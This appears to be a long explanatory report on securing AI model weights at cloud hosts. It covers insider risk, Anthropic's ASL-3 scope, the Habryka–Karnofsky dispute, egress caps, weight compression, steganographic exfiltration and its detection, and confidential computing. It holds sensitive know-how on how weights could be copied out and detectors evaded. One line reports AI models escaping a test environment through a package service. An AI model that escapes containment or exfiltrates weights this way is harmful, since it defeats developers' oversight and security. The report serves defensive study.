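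A clean Type 2 report is good evidence that the host has ordinary security routines and mostly follows them, which rules out a lot of carelessness. Preparing for the audit may also make a company fix problems it had put off.

A SOC 2 report is much better evidence that a host follows its own controls than that a capable attacker would fail. Auditors check samples of records against the controls the host has described. They don't normally try to break in, and a host can follow its code review procedure while reviewers overlook a missing ownership check. Microsoft's cloud services had SOC 2 reports in 2023, when a signing key two years past its planned retirement still worked. A SOC 2 report also doesn't place a host on RAND's scale, because it doesn't specify which attackers the system should withstand.

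The audit's scope can also be narrow, because the host decides which services to include and may leave out research machines. It may also exclude its suppliers' controls, which accountants call the carve-out method. A breach through a supplier, like the second one at Fireworks, can then begin somewhere the auditors never examined. Many audit reports also list controls that customers must operate themselves.

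David argues that customers of AI suppliers should ask what the supplier holds and what else it can reach, and that they can't learn this from a SOC 2 badge. A developer choosing a host for an unreleased model could read the full SOC 2 report, check whether it covers the systems that will store the weights, and ask which suppliers it leaves out. The developer would learn more by placing a worthless dummy model on the host, protecting it exactly like the real one, and paying a skilled team to try to copy it out.

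## What the host's own staff could reach

Some of the host's own staff already have the access that an outsider would have to steal. If skilled outsiders tried and failed to copy a dummy model, the developer would therefore learn that the host can keep strangers out, but much less about the risk from its staff.

### Who can touch a machine that runs a model

Most people at a cloud company have no access to the machines that run customers' software. Hosts don't publish how they divide the work of running these machines for Claude or GPT models, but a large cloud generally needs people in the following jobs.

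| Host staff | What they can reach | What normally stops them from taking weights |
|---|---|---|
| Technicians who replace faulty parts | The hardware, for short periods | Encrypted disks, cameras, records of who entered |
| Engineers who maintain the base software | Code that runs on thousands of machines | Review by colleagues, signed updates, logs |
| The team that runs the model service | In a host-operated deployment, the accounts that load the weights | Limited permissions, a second person's approval, logs |
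| Staff who manage logins and encryption keys | The power to grant access to others, or to themselves | Approval rules, logs |
| Executives | Usually nothing directly, but they can give orders and waive checks | The law, and colleagues who refuse |

Technicians have the most obvious access, but it is probably the least useful. Chip memory loses its contents soon after the power goes off, so a stolen chip is blank. A large model is also spread across many chips. A two-terabyte model needs at least 11 chips with 192 gigabytes of memory each, so reading one running chip would reveal less than a tenth of the model. An engineer who can change the software that loads the model has a better chance of stealing it, even remotely, because that software handles all the weights.

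Cloud companies encrypt the disks that store weights, which works well against someone who steals a disk but doesn't protect weights in use. To run the model, the machine fetches a key, decrypts the weights and copies them into the chips' memory, because the chips can't calculate with encrypted numbers. A popular model stays loaded as long as customers keep using it, so a readable copy is in memory day and night. Someone who controls the machine can copy that memory, or alter the loading software to send a second copy elsewhere. Confidential computing is meant to protect weights while they are in use.

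An unreleased model sits on fewer machines than a released one, so the host's staff have fewer places to reach it. But the engineers who install it probably have broader access than usual while they are still fixing faults.

### The thieves that Anthropic tries to stop

Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, a voluntary framework for managing catastrophic risks from its models, includes a set of safeguards called AI Safety Level 3 (ASL-3). Anthropic first applied these safeguards to Claude Opus 4 in May 2025. The ASL-3 security standard requires Anthropic to be "highly protected against most attackers' attempts at stealing model weights", according to Anthropic's *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (2025).

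"Most attackers" covers political hackers, criminal gangs, terrorists, corporate espionage teams, Anthropic's own employees, and state programmes that attack widely without targeting anyone in particular. It excludes states that target Anthropic specifically, and about ten other groups with a state's resources and the skill to build attacks that exploit unknown flaws. Anthropic excluded them because it reasoned that the model would add little to the harm they can already do.

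The standard also leaves out many insiders. Until 14 May 2025, Anthropic explicitly excluded only "highly sophisticated state-compromised insiders" (roughly, skilled staff under a state's control). Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2* (2025) took effect that day, eight days before Opus 4 came out, and excluded every state-compromised insider and every "sophisticated insider". Despite its name, the second category is based on access rather than skill, and covers any insider who has standing access to "systems that process model weights" or may request temporary access to them. Anthropic still promised robust controls against basic insiders, who have no such access.

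Anthropic calls this a minor revision in the changelog of its *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026). It reasoned that the danger ASL-3 addresses comes mainly from large numbers of people using an unguarded model to make weapons such as pathogens, and that a jailbreak is a more likely route to that than theft. It also thought that few employees were capable of stealing the weights.

Critics replied that hackers commonly break in by taking over an employee's account. A company that can't withstand a dishonest employee with access may not withstand a criminal gang that has stolen that employee's login. Anthropic requires a second person to approve access to the weights, which helps against both threats.

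The reasoning also suits Opus 4 better than Mythos Preview. The main danger of Mythos Preview was hacking, and a single thief could do a lot of damage with one copy. Yet Anthropic's policy has no threshold for hacking ability, according to *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), a security blogger's account of the original report. In August, Anthropic still placed sophisticated insiders and the most capable state hackers outside the scope of its ASL-3 security standard, and said no frontier developer could currently stop them.

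### Habryka's argument

Anthropic announced in November 2025 that Microsoft would offer Claude on its cloud. The same day, Oliver Habryka (2025), in *Anthropic is (probably) not meeting its RSP security commitments*, argued that Anthropic was probably breaking its own policy. Habryka runs LessWrong, an online forum where many AI safety researchers write. He was concerned about whether the policy meant anything, and did not think Anthropic's choice of hosts was especially reckless.

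His argument has five premises:

1. A developer's weights are no safer than the hosts that store them.
2. Anthropic promised protection from corporate espionage teams, with no exception for teams at its hosts.
3. Claude's weights are in many ordinary Amazon, Google and Microsoft data centres.
4. If a senior executive at a host approved the theft, its espionage team would have almost unlimited physical access to the machines.
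5. With that access, a competent team could extract the weights without much difficulty.

If all five are true, Anthropic is exposed to a group that it promised to withstand.

The first premise is hard to dispute. Anthropic made a similar point in August 2026, warning that its exposure grows as it adds computing power from providers whose security is unevenly developed.

To defend the second point, Habryka considered whether Amazon and Google might belong to the ten or so excluded groups with a state's resources. He thought they did not, because they could open up their own servers without needing an unknown software flaw. He also doubted that a list long enough to include both companies could stop at about ten.

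Habryka inferred the third premise from the regions where each cloud offers Claude. The inference is sound for Amazon, which itself runs Claude on Bedrock. It is weaker for Microsoft, because Anthropic sells some models through Microsoft's catalogue but runs them on what it calls its own infrastructure.

For the fourth, he thought it unlikely that Anthropic had its own cameras in the hosts' buildings, or access records that the hosts couldn't alter. A team with an executive's backing could change the host's access records. It could also divert a new copy of the model to its own machine, so it wouldn't need to open a server.

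The fifth premise matters most, and Habryka's evidence for it was indirect. He cited the difficulty of defending any machine an attacker physically controls, and a paper in which Anthropic describes what data centres would need to keep a running model secret even from the data centres' owners. Most of those measures were not standard practice, so he took the paper as evidence that Anthropic's hosts lacked them. That is a reasonable guess, though a host could have adopted some of them privately.

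One commenter answered that being near a machine isn't the same as having access to its data. AWS built Nitro, the system underneath its rented servers, so that none of its staff can log in to a customer's machine. The security company NCC Group reviewed the design and found no gaps that would undermine this claim. This is a good answer to the risk of an employee logging in remotely, but a poor one to Habryka's thieves, who would take the server apart, because NCC did not test attacks on opened hardware. Nitro also protects customers from AWS, but on Bedrock the "customer" that holds the weights is another AWS team. AWS says its operators are also locked out of Mantle, its newer software for running Bedrock models.

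In an earlier discussion, another commenter complained that Habryka had not named a specific attack that existing controls would miss. The commenter argued that the same cloud companies hold top-secret US government data, so they know how to guard against their own staff. Habryka replied that Claude, as far as he knew, ran in their ordinary data centres, and offered to bet at two to one that an independent expert would agree with him. Neither had seen Anthropic's arrangements with its hosts, so they were arguing about what to assume when a company keeps its security private.

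Habryka also claimed, with less confidence, that Microsoft's security was so much weaker than Amazon's or Google's that ordinary outside attackers might now reach Claude's weights. The 2024 review of Microsoft's email breach supports his low opinion of the company's general security, but it didn't cover the machines that run AI models.

### What Anthropic's staff replied

Jason Clinton, Anthropic's deputy chief information security officer, answered that ASL-3 protections apply everywhere Anthropic deploys its models, including other companies' clouds. He wrote that Anthropic had made no exceptions, but that he could not discuss specific partnerships.

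Anthropic's documents from May 2025 support him on the first point. Anthropic requires hosts to have security controls equivalent to its own, including role-based access, audit logs, approval before anyone deploys a model, and protection against insiders. It also lists attacks on cloud companies among the ways someone might steal the weights. But the host operates these controls. They should stop a curious technician, but an executive who wanted the weights might be able to switch them off.

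Habryka therefore asked whether the weights would be safe even if a host's executives backed the theft. According to Habryka, Clinton replied briefly that the May 2025 policy change addressed the concern.

Holden Karnofsky, who also works at Anthropic, made that argument at greater length. He wrote that Habryka's scenario was outside the policy's scope, and that this was separate from Clinton's point about cloud security. He also doubted that the cloud companies had teams whose job was to steal from partners, or that their executives would approve such theft unless AI became far more capable than it was in 2025.

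Clinton's and Karnofsky's answers are compatible, because Anthropic might require the same controls everywhere without designing them to stop the host's own staff.

Karnofsky also gave a reason not to worry much about hosts at this level of capability. He was mainly concerned about individual terrorists and small groups, and Amazon isn't going to build a biological weapon. If a host copied the model and kept it secure, terrorists would be no closer to having it. But a secret copy would probably be less secure than the official one, because the thieves couldn't ask their company's security department to guard it without revealing the theft.

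### Are the host's staff insiders?

The May 2025 change excludes host staff from ASL-3 only if they count as insiders. Habryka had assumed that "insiders" meant people who work at Anthropic, and perhaps some contractors. He wrote that everyone he had asked read it the same way, and that he was about 75% confident a neutral judge would agree. Karnofsky pointed to the definition used by the US cybersecurity agency CISA, which covers anyone with authorised access to an organisation's resources, whoever employs them.

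Anthropic's wording supports Habryka's reading. The footnote defining the two kinds of insider is attached to the words "internal employees", and the explanation of the change refers to "the relatively small number of employees who might be capable of model theft". Neither phrase naturally describes a Google technician. Usage elsewhere is less clear. One participant searched RAND's study and found that it gives company employees as an example of insiders, which leaves room for others. But almost every passage on the subject concerns only employees.

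The two readings exclude very different numbers of people. Habryka estimated that Karnofsky's definition covered 2,000 to 3,000 people, whereas he and the others he had asked had expected 50 to 100. These are personal guesses, and Karnofsky disputed the larger one. He thought insiders at Anthropic would outnumber those at its hosts, and nowhere near thousands of host staff had authorised access to the weights.

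A larger group is riskier because a spy agency could bribe or threaten any of its members. Suppose each person has a one in 10,000 chance per year of agreeing to help a thief, independently of the others. The chance that at least one person agrees in a given year is then about 0.7% in a group of 75 and about 22% in a group of 2,500. Most of those who agreed would still have to get past the host's controls.

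Karnofsky and Habryka had understood "access" differently. Habryka took it to mean being able to get to the machines, while Karnofsky meant permission to handle the weights and said he wasn't sure why the policy referred to "systems that process model weights" instead. Under Karnofsky's interpretation, a data centre manager who has keys to the building but no permission to handle the weights isn't a sophisticated insider, and so falls within the scope of ASL-3. Karnofsky confirmed that this was his view.

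This largely shifted the dispute from wording to security. If the manager is in scope, Anthropic has promised to stop him, so the remaining question is whether it can. Karnofsky's impression was that it could, but he noted that he did not know all the details of how Anthropic had checked its hosts. Habryka thought it unlikely, and still believed that hundreds of people, or perhaps only tens depending on whom Anthropic had authorised, had both the opportunity and a motive to take the weights.

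Whether Anthropic broke its promise depends partly on what "insider" means, which Anthropic could clarify with one sentence in its policy. The definition wouldn't affect how hard it is to copy weights from a running server or whether Anthropic would notice. A skilled team could test both by attacking a real server with the host's permission.

Karnofsky said he would press for clearer wording in the next version of the policy. Anthropic repeated the definition in its February 2026 Risk Report without stating whether it covers host staff. It still listed corporate espionage among the threats that ASL-3 should stop, and acknowledged that defending against sophisticated insiders would take more security investment than it had made so far.

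### Supplier, investor, customer and rival

Each of Anthropic's three main hosts has several other relationships with it.

| Host | What it supplies | Investment in Anthropic | How it uses Claude | Its own AI interests |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Amazon | Chips, data centres, Bedrock | At least $8 billion | In its Alexa+ assistant | Nova models |
| Google | TPUs, data centres, its Agent Platform | At least $3 billion | As a Project Glasswing partner | Gemini models |
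| Microsoft | Data centres, Foundry | Up to $5 billion, promised in November 2025 | In its Copilot products | MAI models and a large stake in OpenAI |

Most of these ties make theft less attractive. A host that stole Claude's weights would endanger its investment in Anthropic, its income from renting machines to the company and its commission on Claude sales. It would also frighten its other customers, who trust it with their secrets.

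Competing with Anthropic gives a host a reason to copy Claude's weights, though how strong a reason depends on the host. Google already has frontier models, so it would gain less from a copy than a company that was further behind. Even a strong rival could learn from the weights how Anthropic structures its models, and could run unlimited experiments without paying Anthropic or leaving a record there. Selling a product based on the copy would be much riskier, because many engineers would have to know about it and the product's answers might reveal its source.

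Hosts can also get what they want legally. Microsoft has a long-term licence to OpenAI's models, so it has little reason to steal them.

A milder conflict of interest arises with every unreleased model. The host's cloud staff have to prepare for the launch, so they may know the model's name, its approximate release date and how many machines it needs. Others at the same company may be working on a competing model. The host can set rules to keep the two groups apart, but a casual remark between them would leave no log, and it could hurt the developer even if nobody accessed the weights.

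At the highest threshold in its policy, where AI can automate AI research, Anthropic recommends security against the strongest plausible attackers. But it says that companies bound by a credible shared safety regime need not treat each other as threats to their model weights. No such regime exists yet, so by that logic a developer with such models would have to treat its rivals Google and Microsoft as possible thieves.

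### Would a host risk it?

Habryka guessed that there was a 50% chance that at least one of the three companies had a team capable of the theft, and about a 6% chance that any of them would consider an attempt worth the risk within the next year. The year ended in November 2026 with no publicly known attempt, but this is weak evidence of whether the 6% guess was accurate, because a 6% event usually doesn't happen and a successful theft might remain secret.

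The entrepreneur Max Hodak told Habryka that if Microsoft were caught stealing Claude, the damage to its market value would far exceed any benefit. Habryka asked him to suppose that 30% of Microsoft's share price depended on having the best model, that stealing Claude made Microsoft 10 percentage points more likely to have it, and that the chance of getting caught was 10%.

The expected gain in that example is 30% × 10%, or 3% of the company's value. The expected loss is 10% of what the company would lose if caught, so the theft would pay if exposure cost it less than 30% of its value. Volkswagen's shares fell by about a third in two days after its cheating on emissions tests came to light in September 2015. With a fall of that size, the expected loss would slightly exceed the expected gain, even on Habryka's favourable numbers.

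The calculation also leaves out the risk to executives, who could go to prison for a theft that would mostly benefit shareholders. Hodak objected that executives would go to prison, and put the chance that Microsoft had a team for spying on its own US customers at practically zero. Habryka answered that Volkswagen's managers had committed fraud with much less to gain. Under US law, stealing trade secrets can bring up to ten years in prison, and the company can be fined up to three times the secret's value.

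Theft ordered by a host's leadership therefore seems unlikely, and Habryka's 6% estimate looks high. But leaders would have more reason to risk it if frontier models became much more valuable, a possibility Karnofsky allows for in his qualification about future capabilities.

An employee acting alone, or for a foreign government, is a more realistic danger. Possible damage to the host's share price doesn't deter someone who plans to leave the country. In one such case at Google, an engineer named Linwei Ding copied more than a thousand confidential files about the company's AI chips and data centres to a personal account while secretly working with Chinese technology companies. A US jury convicted him in January 2026. The files described Google's own technology and contained no developer's model weights, but such information would help someone attack the machines that run the models.

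An employee like Ding would have less power than the team in Habryka's scenario, because he couldn't order colleagues to ignore what he was doing. The ordinary controls in the first table should stop many such people. ASL-3 includes no commitment to stop those who count as state-compromised insiders, whichever company employs them.

### The record of leaked and stolen weights

The two best-known leaks of weights came through people who had received a copy from the developer.

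In February 2023, Meta offered the weights of its LLaMA models to researchers who applied for them. About a week later, somebody posted a public download link on the message board 4chan. Meta asked websites to remove copies, but it couldn't get the models back.

In January 2024 an anonymous user uploaded Miqu, a compressed version of an older Mistral model, to Hugging Face. Mistral's chief executive, Arthur Mensch, said an employee of an early-access customer had leaked it. He also said the copy carried a watermark, so at least one developer has marked the weights it sends to customers.

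Neither leak required a break-in or involved a cloud company's staff. A host also receives a copy of the weights from the developer, but it has much better security than a typical research group and far more to lose. The leaks are stronger evidence against giving weights to many small partners than against using Amazon or Google.

The *International AI Safety Report* identified no confirmed theft of weights as of December 2025. The closest case since then is the first Fireworks AI breach. It happened at a host, but investigators blamed an outside criminal group.

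*Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* attributes the April 2026 leak of access to Mythos Preview to contractors at data-labelling companies. They exploited a flaw in a data collection platform to obtain an API key, and could use the model for about two weeks. Anthropic contained the problem within 90 minutes of learning about it and reported that nobody had accessed any weights. In Bloomberg's somewhat different account, a contractor's worker used permissions that came with the job.

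No host's employee is publicly known to have stolen a developer's weights. That is mildly reassuring, but the record is short. Amazon has offered Claude since 2023 and Google since 2024, which makes about six years of hosting between them by the end of 2026. If each host had a 39% chance per year of a theft that became public, the chance of six years without one would still be about one in 20 (0.61^6 ≈ 5%). The record can rule out frequent public thefts, but it is too short to separate a yearly risk of 1% from one of 10%, and it excludes any thefts that stayed secret.

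Anthropic expects stealing a model's weights to become relatively more attractive as developers check customers more strictly and make distillation harder.

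## Making weights hard to copy out

A thief who gets past a host's logins, or works for the host, still has to move the weights elsewhere. Karvonen (2024) points out in *Using an LLM perplexity filter to detect weight exfiltration* that weights can leave a data centre only if someone physically carries them out or sends them over the internet connection. The connection is easier to control because weights are far larger than almost anything else a model's servers need to send.

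An egress limit caps how much data can leave a protected network in a given time. Ryan Greenblatt argued for one in *Preventing model exfiltration with upload limits*, a 2024 blog post from the AI safety organisation Redwood Research. The servers that run a model mostly send out short text answers. If the cap is only just high enough for those answers, even someone who controls all of the servers can't get the weights out quickly.

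### How long a copy takes

The weights of a hypothetical model with one trillion parameters, stored at one byte each, fill one terabyte, or eight trillion bits. Dividing that size by the cap gives the shortest possible time for a theft.

| Cap | Data that can leave per day | Time to copy 1 terabyte |
|---|---|---|
| 10 gigabits a second | 108 terabytes | 13 minutes |
| 100 megabits a second | 1.1 terabytes | 22 hours |
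| 1 megabit a second | 10.8 gigabytes | 93 days |

Suppose the model's users receive a billion tokens of answers a day. At about four bytes per token, that is 4 gigabytes, so the weights are as large as 250 days of answers. Spread evenly over the day, the answers need less than 0.4 megabits a second, so the lowest cap in the table leaves room for busy hours.

To use the whole cap, a thief would have to block the model's answers, which customers would notice. A thief who took only the unused 6.8 gigabytes a day would need about 147 days to copy out the weights, and longer if they tried to avoid notice.

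Rinberg, Karvonen and colleagues (2025), in *Verifying LLM Inference to Detect Model Weight Exfiltration*, explain why the delay matters. A theft that takes minutes is over before anyone can respond, while one that takes days or weeks gives the security team a chance to stop it. If the theft takes months or years, the model may have lost most of its value by the end. At Anthropic's pace of releases, a copy finished after 147 days would be several models behind, though it could still be dangerous.

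The cap doesn't stop an intruder from using the model inside the data centre. Greenblatt thought that unmonitored use there would probably be much less bad than theft, but could still cause huge problems.

### Why a preview can have a tighter cap

A popular model needs a much higher cap. *Text compression can help secure model weights*, a 2026 post on the forum LessWrong, estimates that OpenAI produces about a terabyte of text a day and that a frontier model is about the same size. A cap high enough for that traffic would let a thief copy out the weights in about a day. Both figures are rough, and a commenter estimated 1 to 10 terabytes of text per data centre.

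In 2024, Greenblatt thought that a developer's best model might generate no more tokens in its lifetime than it has parameters, though he was very unsure of the ratio. That now looks too optimistic for popular models, but it may still hold for a model that only a few people can use.

A billion tokens a day would give each of 1,000 preview users a million. That is plenty for people typing questions, but perhaps not for people running coding agents. The LessWrong post estimates that a group of about 20 AI safety researchers and their agents produces 5 gigabytes of outgoing data a week. At that rate, 1,000 users would produce 36 gigabytes a day, and the weights would be only as large as 28 days of traffic.

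The cap can be tightest between staging and preview, when only a few engineers are checking that the model works. If they generate 10 million tokens a day, the weights are about as large as 68 years of answers. But a cap this tight requires giving the unreleased model its own protected network, because a cap shared with public models has to be high enough for all of them.

### Approval, software and monitoring

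Anthropic introduced egress limits with its ASL-3 safeguards in May 2025. It called them "preliminary" and more experimental than its other measures. It expected to lower the caps until it would be very hard to steal the weights undetected, and thought it might eventually have to keep weights on networks with no outside connection. To set the limits, Anthropic also had to find out what data was leaving its systems, which helped it detect intruders.

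To get access to the weights, an Anthropic employee has to log in with a physical security key, give a reason and get a second person's approval. Someone who takes over one employee's account therefore has to deceive or recruit another person. Once granted, the permission expires automatically.

The second person has to review each request carefully, which is hard when almost all of them are innocent. Anthropic's February *Risk Report* (2026) describes a similar problem with employees who approve many of the commands that Anthropic's coding agent tries to run. Their review appears weak against even simple attempts to make a command look relevant, and Anthropic thinks this is probably because reviewers hardly ever find anything malicious. Requests for weights are presumably rarer and get more attention, but a busy launch could produce a lot of them.

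Anthropic blocks employees' devices from running any program it has not approved in advance. This makes it harder for a thief to install malware on an employee's laptop and use it to reach the weights. Anthropic claims only that these restrictions stop less sophisticated malware, and they do not apply to a host's servers. Code that handles weights has separate protection, including extra reviews and signed changes.

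Monitoring makes the other controls more useful, because a cap on outbound data only slows a theft and someone still has to notice it. Anthropic collects security logs in one place, sends automatic alerts about unusual activity and sets decoys for intruders. In May 2025 it was still working to reduce "exceptions and bypasses" to its controls, gaps that a thief would look for.

By February 2026, Anthropic's list of notable controls had grown to ten. Powerful cloud accounts require a new login every hour, and sensitive systems reject requests from unapproved networks even if the credentials are valid. Another control prevents anyone from writing weights to storage outside Anthropic's security perimeter. Anthropic described the weights as "multi-terabyte" and claimed only that egress limits make a large theft slower and easier to detect.

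*Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* lists the same ten controls and says that Anthropic redacted caveats on six of them, but not which six, so outsiders can't tell whether the egress limits have a serious weakness. Neither the May 2025 report nor the February 2026 one gives the size of the cap, so outsiders also can't work out how long a theft would take.

### Copies made for launch and backup

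A tight cap makes it hard to stage a model in many regions. Delivering a one-terabyte model in an hour takes 2.2 gigabits a second, more than 2,000 times the lowest cap in the table. The developer or the host therefore has to make an exception, which gives a thief a good opportunity because a terabyte leaving that day would not look unusual.

The exception to the egress limit can be narrow, covering one file, one destination and a few hours, with two people approving it. It still fails to protect the weights if the destination is wrong. The Vertex AI flaw that Hadad described in June 2026 could send a customer's model to an attacker's storage during an ordinary upload, and an exception for that upload would have let the model through.

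Greenblatt suggests physically moving the weights from the data centre that trains a model to the one that runs it. The network cap can then stay in place, but the couriers become a security risk. Moving weights this way may be practical for one or two sites, but much less so for a launch in 20 regions.

Extra regions also weaken the cap. Suppose ten regions each have an identical copy and a limit of 1 megabit a second. A thief with access to all ten could take a different tenth of the weights from each, cutting the time from 93 days to about nine. To prevent this, someone has to add up the outgoing traffic from every region. If the copies are on three companies' clouds, the developer is best placed to do this, but it needs each host to share its figures.

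Rinberg and colleagues mention that attackers could also get weights by stealing backups. A cap on the servers that answer requests does not protect a backup stored on a different network. Even Anthropic's safeguards for its less dangerous models include strict rules on copying weights and require storing them only on approved systems. The developer and the host can reduce the risk further by deleting old copies and encrypting the rest with keys stored elsewhere.

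A developer could also mark each copy so that a stolen one can be traced to its source. Brown, Rivera and colleagues (2026), in *Aggressive Compression Enables LLM Weight Theft*, hid a code in a model's weights that could record the time and place of a copy. They recovered the code without errors after training the model further, but did not test whether a thief could deliberately remove it. The mark takes a fraction of a second to compute, so a developer could easily put a different one in each region's copy. It would help investigators only after a theft, and only if somebody found the stolen model.

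### When the host controls the boundary

An egress limit works best when it is enforced by equipment that the thief can't alter. For a building devoted to one model, Greenblatt proposes putting several independent meters on the outgoing cables and using cables that physically can't carry much data. A cloud data centre can't use such cables because it sends out huge amounts of data for its other customers. The host has to limit the traffic from a particular group of machines instead, probably through its own network software, and someone who takes over the systems that manage the network could raise that limit.

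A thief might first copy the weights to another customer's account on the same cloud, which may not count as egress, and then export them from there at leisure. Anthropic's restriction on storage locations should prevent this, but it relies on the cloud's own policy tools, so it would do little against an attacker who controlled them.

Anthropic's May 2025 list of required controls for hosts does not mention egress limits, but the list may be incomplete, so hosts may still have them. On a service like Bedrock, the host would have to set and monitor the limit. If the thief works for the host, a case ASL-3 may or may not cover, the limit is only as effective as the controls on that person.

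Any network can have routes out that its operators have overlooked. In July 2026, OpenAI's models escaped from their test environment through the software that supplied it with program packages. A cap on outbound data therefore has to cover every service that can send data outside the network, including those not intended for that purpose.

### Compressed and hidden copies

The calculations so far assume that the thief copies the weights at full size. Brown and colleagues found that a thief may be able to shrink the weights much more than developers normally do, because the thief can accept a damaged copy and repair it later with further training. They compressed a 1.5-billion-parameter model from 16 bits per parameter to 1.15. After repair, it scored 54.9% on a general knowledge test, down from 56.5%.

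The hypothetical trillion-parameter model would shrink from one terabyte to about 144 gigabytes at that rate. Stealing it at 1 megabit a second would then take 13 days instead of 93.

It is uncertain whether this works for frontier models. A 7-billion-parameter model's score fell from 70.5% to 48.5% when compressed to 1.52 bits per parameter, though the researchers gave it much less repair training. They could reconstruct a 70-billion-parameter model's weights quite accurately from only 0.1 bits per parameter, which suggests that larger models compress better, but they did not test how well the reconstructed model worked. A cautious developer should assume that a useful copy may be a tenth the size of the original.

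Developers can use compression too. The research described in the LessWrong post reduced chatbot answers to about a tenth of their size without changing a word. That would allow a cap about a tenth as high, roughly cancelling out the thief's gain. In a more extreme method, also tested in that research, a strong model helps a weaker one by sending it only ten yes-or-no answers. The weaker model then solved between 7% and 72% of the problems it had previously got wrong, depending on the test, so the method is not ready for customers.

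If the host inspects outgoing data, a thief has to hide the weights in normal-looking answers. Brown and colleagues imagine a thief with 200,000 accounts on a popular service. Each account receives ten pages of text a day, and the thief can use a tenth of that output for hidden data. Stealing a model of GPT-4's reported size would take 6,000 days without compression, or 188 days with 32-fold compression. If each account also received one image a day, the compressed theft would take less than four days, because images can hold far more hidden data.

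A preview makes this much harder, since no thief could plausibly get 200,000 accounts. If the preview produced a billion tokens a day and a tenth of that output could carry the weights, copying all 144 gigabytes would take about a year, and the thief would have to collect the answers sent to every user. Leaving image and audio generation out of the preview would help keep the copying that slow.

A developer can look for data hidden in a model's answers by running the same prompts on a trusted server and comparing the results. Rinberg and colleagues tested this on open-weight models and found that, for one of them, the check limited hidden data to less than 0.5% of the traffic. By their estimate, stealing a one-terabyte model from a busy service would then take more than 200 days instead of about one.

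False alarms may be a bigger problem. The paper's abstract gives a false-alarm rate below 1%, but its list of results gives 0.01%. If the rate is per token, a service that sends a billion tokens a day would have 100,000 false alarms a day even at the lower rate.

Ortega-Fernandez, Kowalczyk and Warr (2026), in *Anytime-valid detection of LLM weight exfiltration*, tried to solve this by combining evidence from many answers. When they set the earlier check to raise an alarm on a single sufficiently suspicious token, it flagged nearly all honest traffic. Their own check had no false alarms in the tests and caught every case of a simple attack on four models, typically within 6 to 14 answers.

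A stronger attack, in which the thief knew the random numbers the server used to pick each word, was harder to catch. At the highest rate of hidden data tested, the check caught every case on two models and almost none on the other two. The tests covered only 250 answers at a time, so longer monitoring might catch more.

On one of the models where the check failed, the thief was hiding about 0.03 bits per token. At that rate, a service producing a billion tokens a day would take more than a century to leak even the compressed copy of the trillion-parameter model, while one sending a terabyte of text a day would take about five months. The same rate is high enough to leak small secrets. A 256-bit encryption key would fit into about 8,400 tokens, or a few long answers. Ortega-Fernandez and colleagues acknowledge that their check limits this channel but can't eliminate it.

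Checking answers also requires another copy of the weights on the trusted server, which needs protection too. Someone must be able to see the prompts and answers. On Bedrock that is AWS, so Anthropic couldn't use the method there to check on AWS's own staff.

### Carrying the weights out

A network cap does not stop someone who removes hardware. At a gigabyte per second, a thief could save a readable copy of the one-terabyte model to a portable drive in about 17 minutes, then carry the drive out in a pocket. Brown and colleagues exclude this kind of thief from their study.

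Greenblatt made the same exception in his estimates. He gave a 25% chance that upload limits could fairly cheaply prevent theft by anyone who doesn't get past the data centre's physical security, and a 60% chance that limiting uploads and compressing answers would be a useful defence even without a strong guarantee. He wrote that he wasn't a security expert, and he made these estimates before the recent results on compressing weights.

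Redwood Research's post proposes protecting the building with a single entrance, searches of everyone who leaves, and maintenance in groups of five who watch each other. A developer could build such a place for its most dangerous model. Running an ordinary cloud data centre this way would be much harder, because technicians there replace parts for many customers. The host could at least destroy faulty drives on site, so that nobody has a reason to take one out of the building.

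Another approach is to make the hardware useless to anyone who steals it. For *AI Security Priorities*, Gekker, Steratore and colleagues (2026) asked leaders in industry, government and civil society to rank ways of improving AI security. A tamper-resistant hardware module for storing weights ranked eighth in importance, but it still has to be designed and built.

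## Keeping weights encrypted while the model runs

Encryption is meant to make stolen weights useless without a key, whereas an egress limit slows down a thief who already has readable weights.

Encrypting weights on disk and in transit between machines is routine, but it protects them better if the developer encrypts them itself and keeps the key. If a model's owner had done this, an attacker using the Vertex AI upload flaw that Hadad found would have received only unreadable data.

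Neither kind of encryption protects weights in use, because the chips need them decrypted. Homomorphic encryption allows calculations on encrypted numbers, but Pattern Labs and Anthropic's *Confidential Inference Systems* (2025) judged it too immature for models of this size. Confidential computing is a compromise that keeps the weights encrypted everywhere except inside a protected area of the hardware, called an enclave or trusted execution environment. Even the machine's operating system can't read the enclave's memory or use debugging tools on it.

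### From the developer's key to a running model

Pattern Labs, a security company since renamed Irregular, worked with Anthropic on a reference design for such a system. If a developer used it to put a new model on a host's machine, the process would go roughly like this:

1. The developer encrypts the weights and puts the encrypted file in ordinary cloud storage. A separate key service holds the key.
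2. The host starts a small program, the loader, inside an enclave. The loader contains no secrets, so everyone involved can inspect its code.
3. The hardware computes a hash of the software it has started, a short fingerprint that changes if anyone alters the software. It signs the hash along with a new public key that belongs to the loader. This signed report is the attestation.
4. The key service checks the signature and compares the hash with a list of approved software. If both are in order, it encrypts the weights' key with the loader's public key and sends it back.
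5. The loader decrypts the weights inside the protected area and passes them to the AI chips.

The enclave has no network connection of its own, so the host's software carries all these messages. This is safe because only the loader has the private key needed to open the reply in step 4. If a host engineer changes the loading software to save a second copy of the weights, the software's hash changes and the key service does not release the key.

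The last step depends on the AI chips, which are separate from the main processor. Some chips have their own protected area and attestation, and can receive the weights over an encrypted link. With others, the main processor's enclave has to send the weights to the chip unencrypted. Pattern Labs and Anthropic warn that this second arrangement isn't fully secure.

A developer can keep the weights encrypted without also hiding customers' prompts from the host. On a service like Bedrock, AWS could still read prompts to look for misuse, even if it couldn't read the weights.

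### Who holds the key

The design is only as strong as the key service, which can run in three places.

| Where the key service runs | Advantage | Weakness |
|---|---|---|
| In the developer's account on the host's cloud | Easy to set up, and may support enclaves already | The host, or a thief with the developer's administrator account, could change the rules and decrypt the weights |
| On the developer's own machine elsewhere | The host can't change the rules | The developer has to build and defend the service and its connection to the host |
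| Inside the enclave | The key never leaves the protected area | Hard to build, partly because some enclaves have no permanent storage |

The first option undermines the purpose if the developer is worried about the host. According to Pattern Labs and Anthropic, the third option is effectively required to meet RAND's SL4 and SL5.

Another suggestion is to keep the key service offline except when a machine has to load the weights. This seems well suited to an unreleased model because, during staging, a machine may need the key only a few times a week, and someone can match each request to a planned installation. After launch, machines start and stop all day as demand changes, so the service would have to stay online.

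Egress limits are still useful because a thief might take the encrypted file and wait for the key to leak or for someone to break the encryption.

### Whom the developer must still trust

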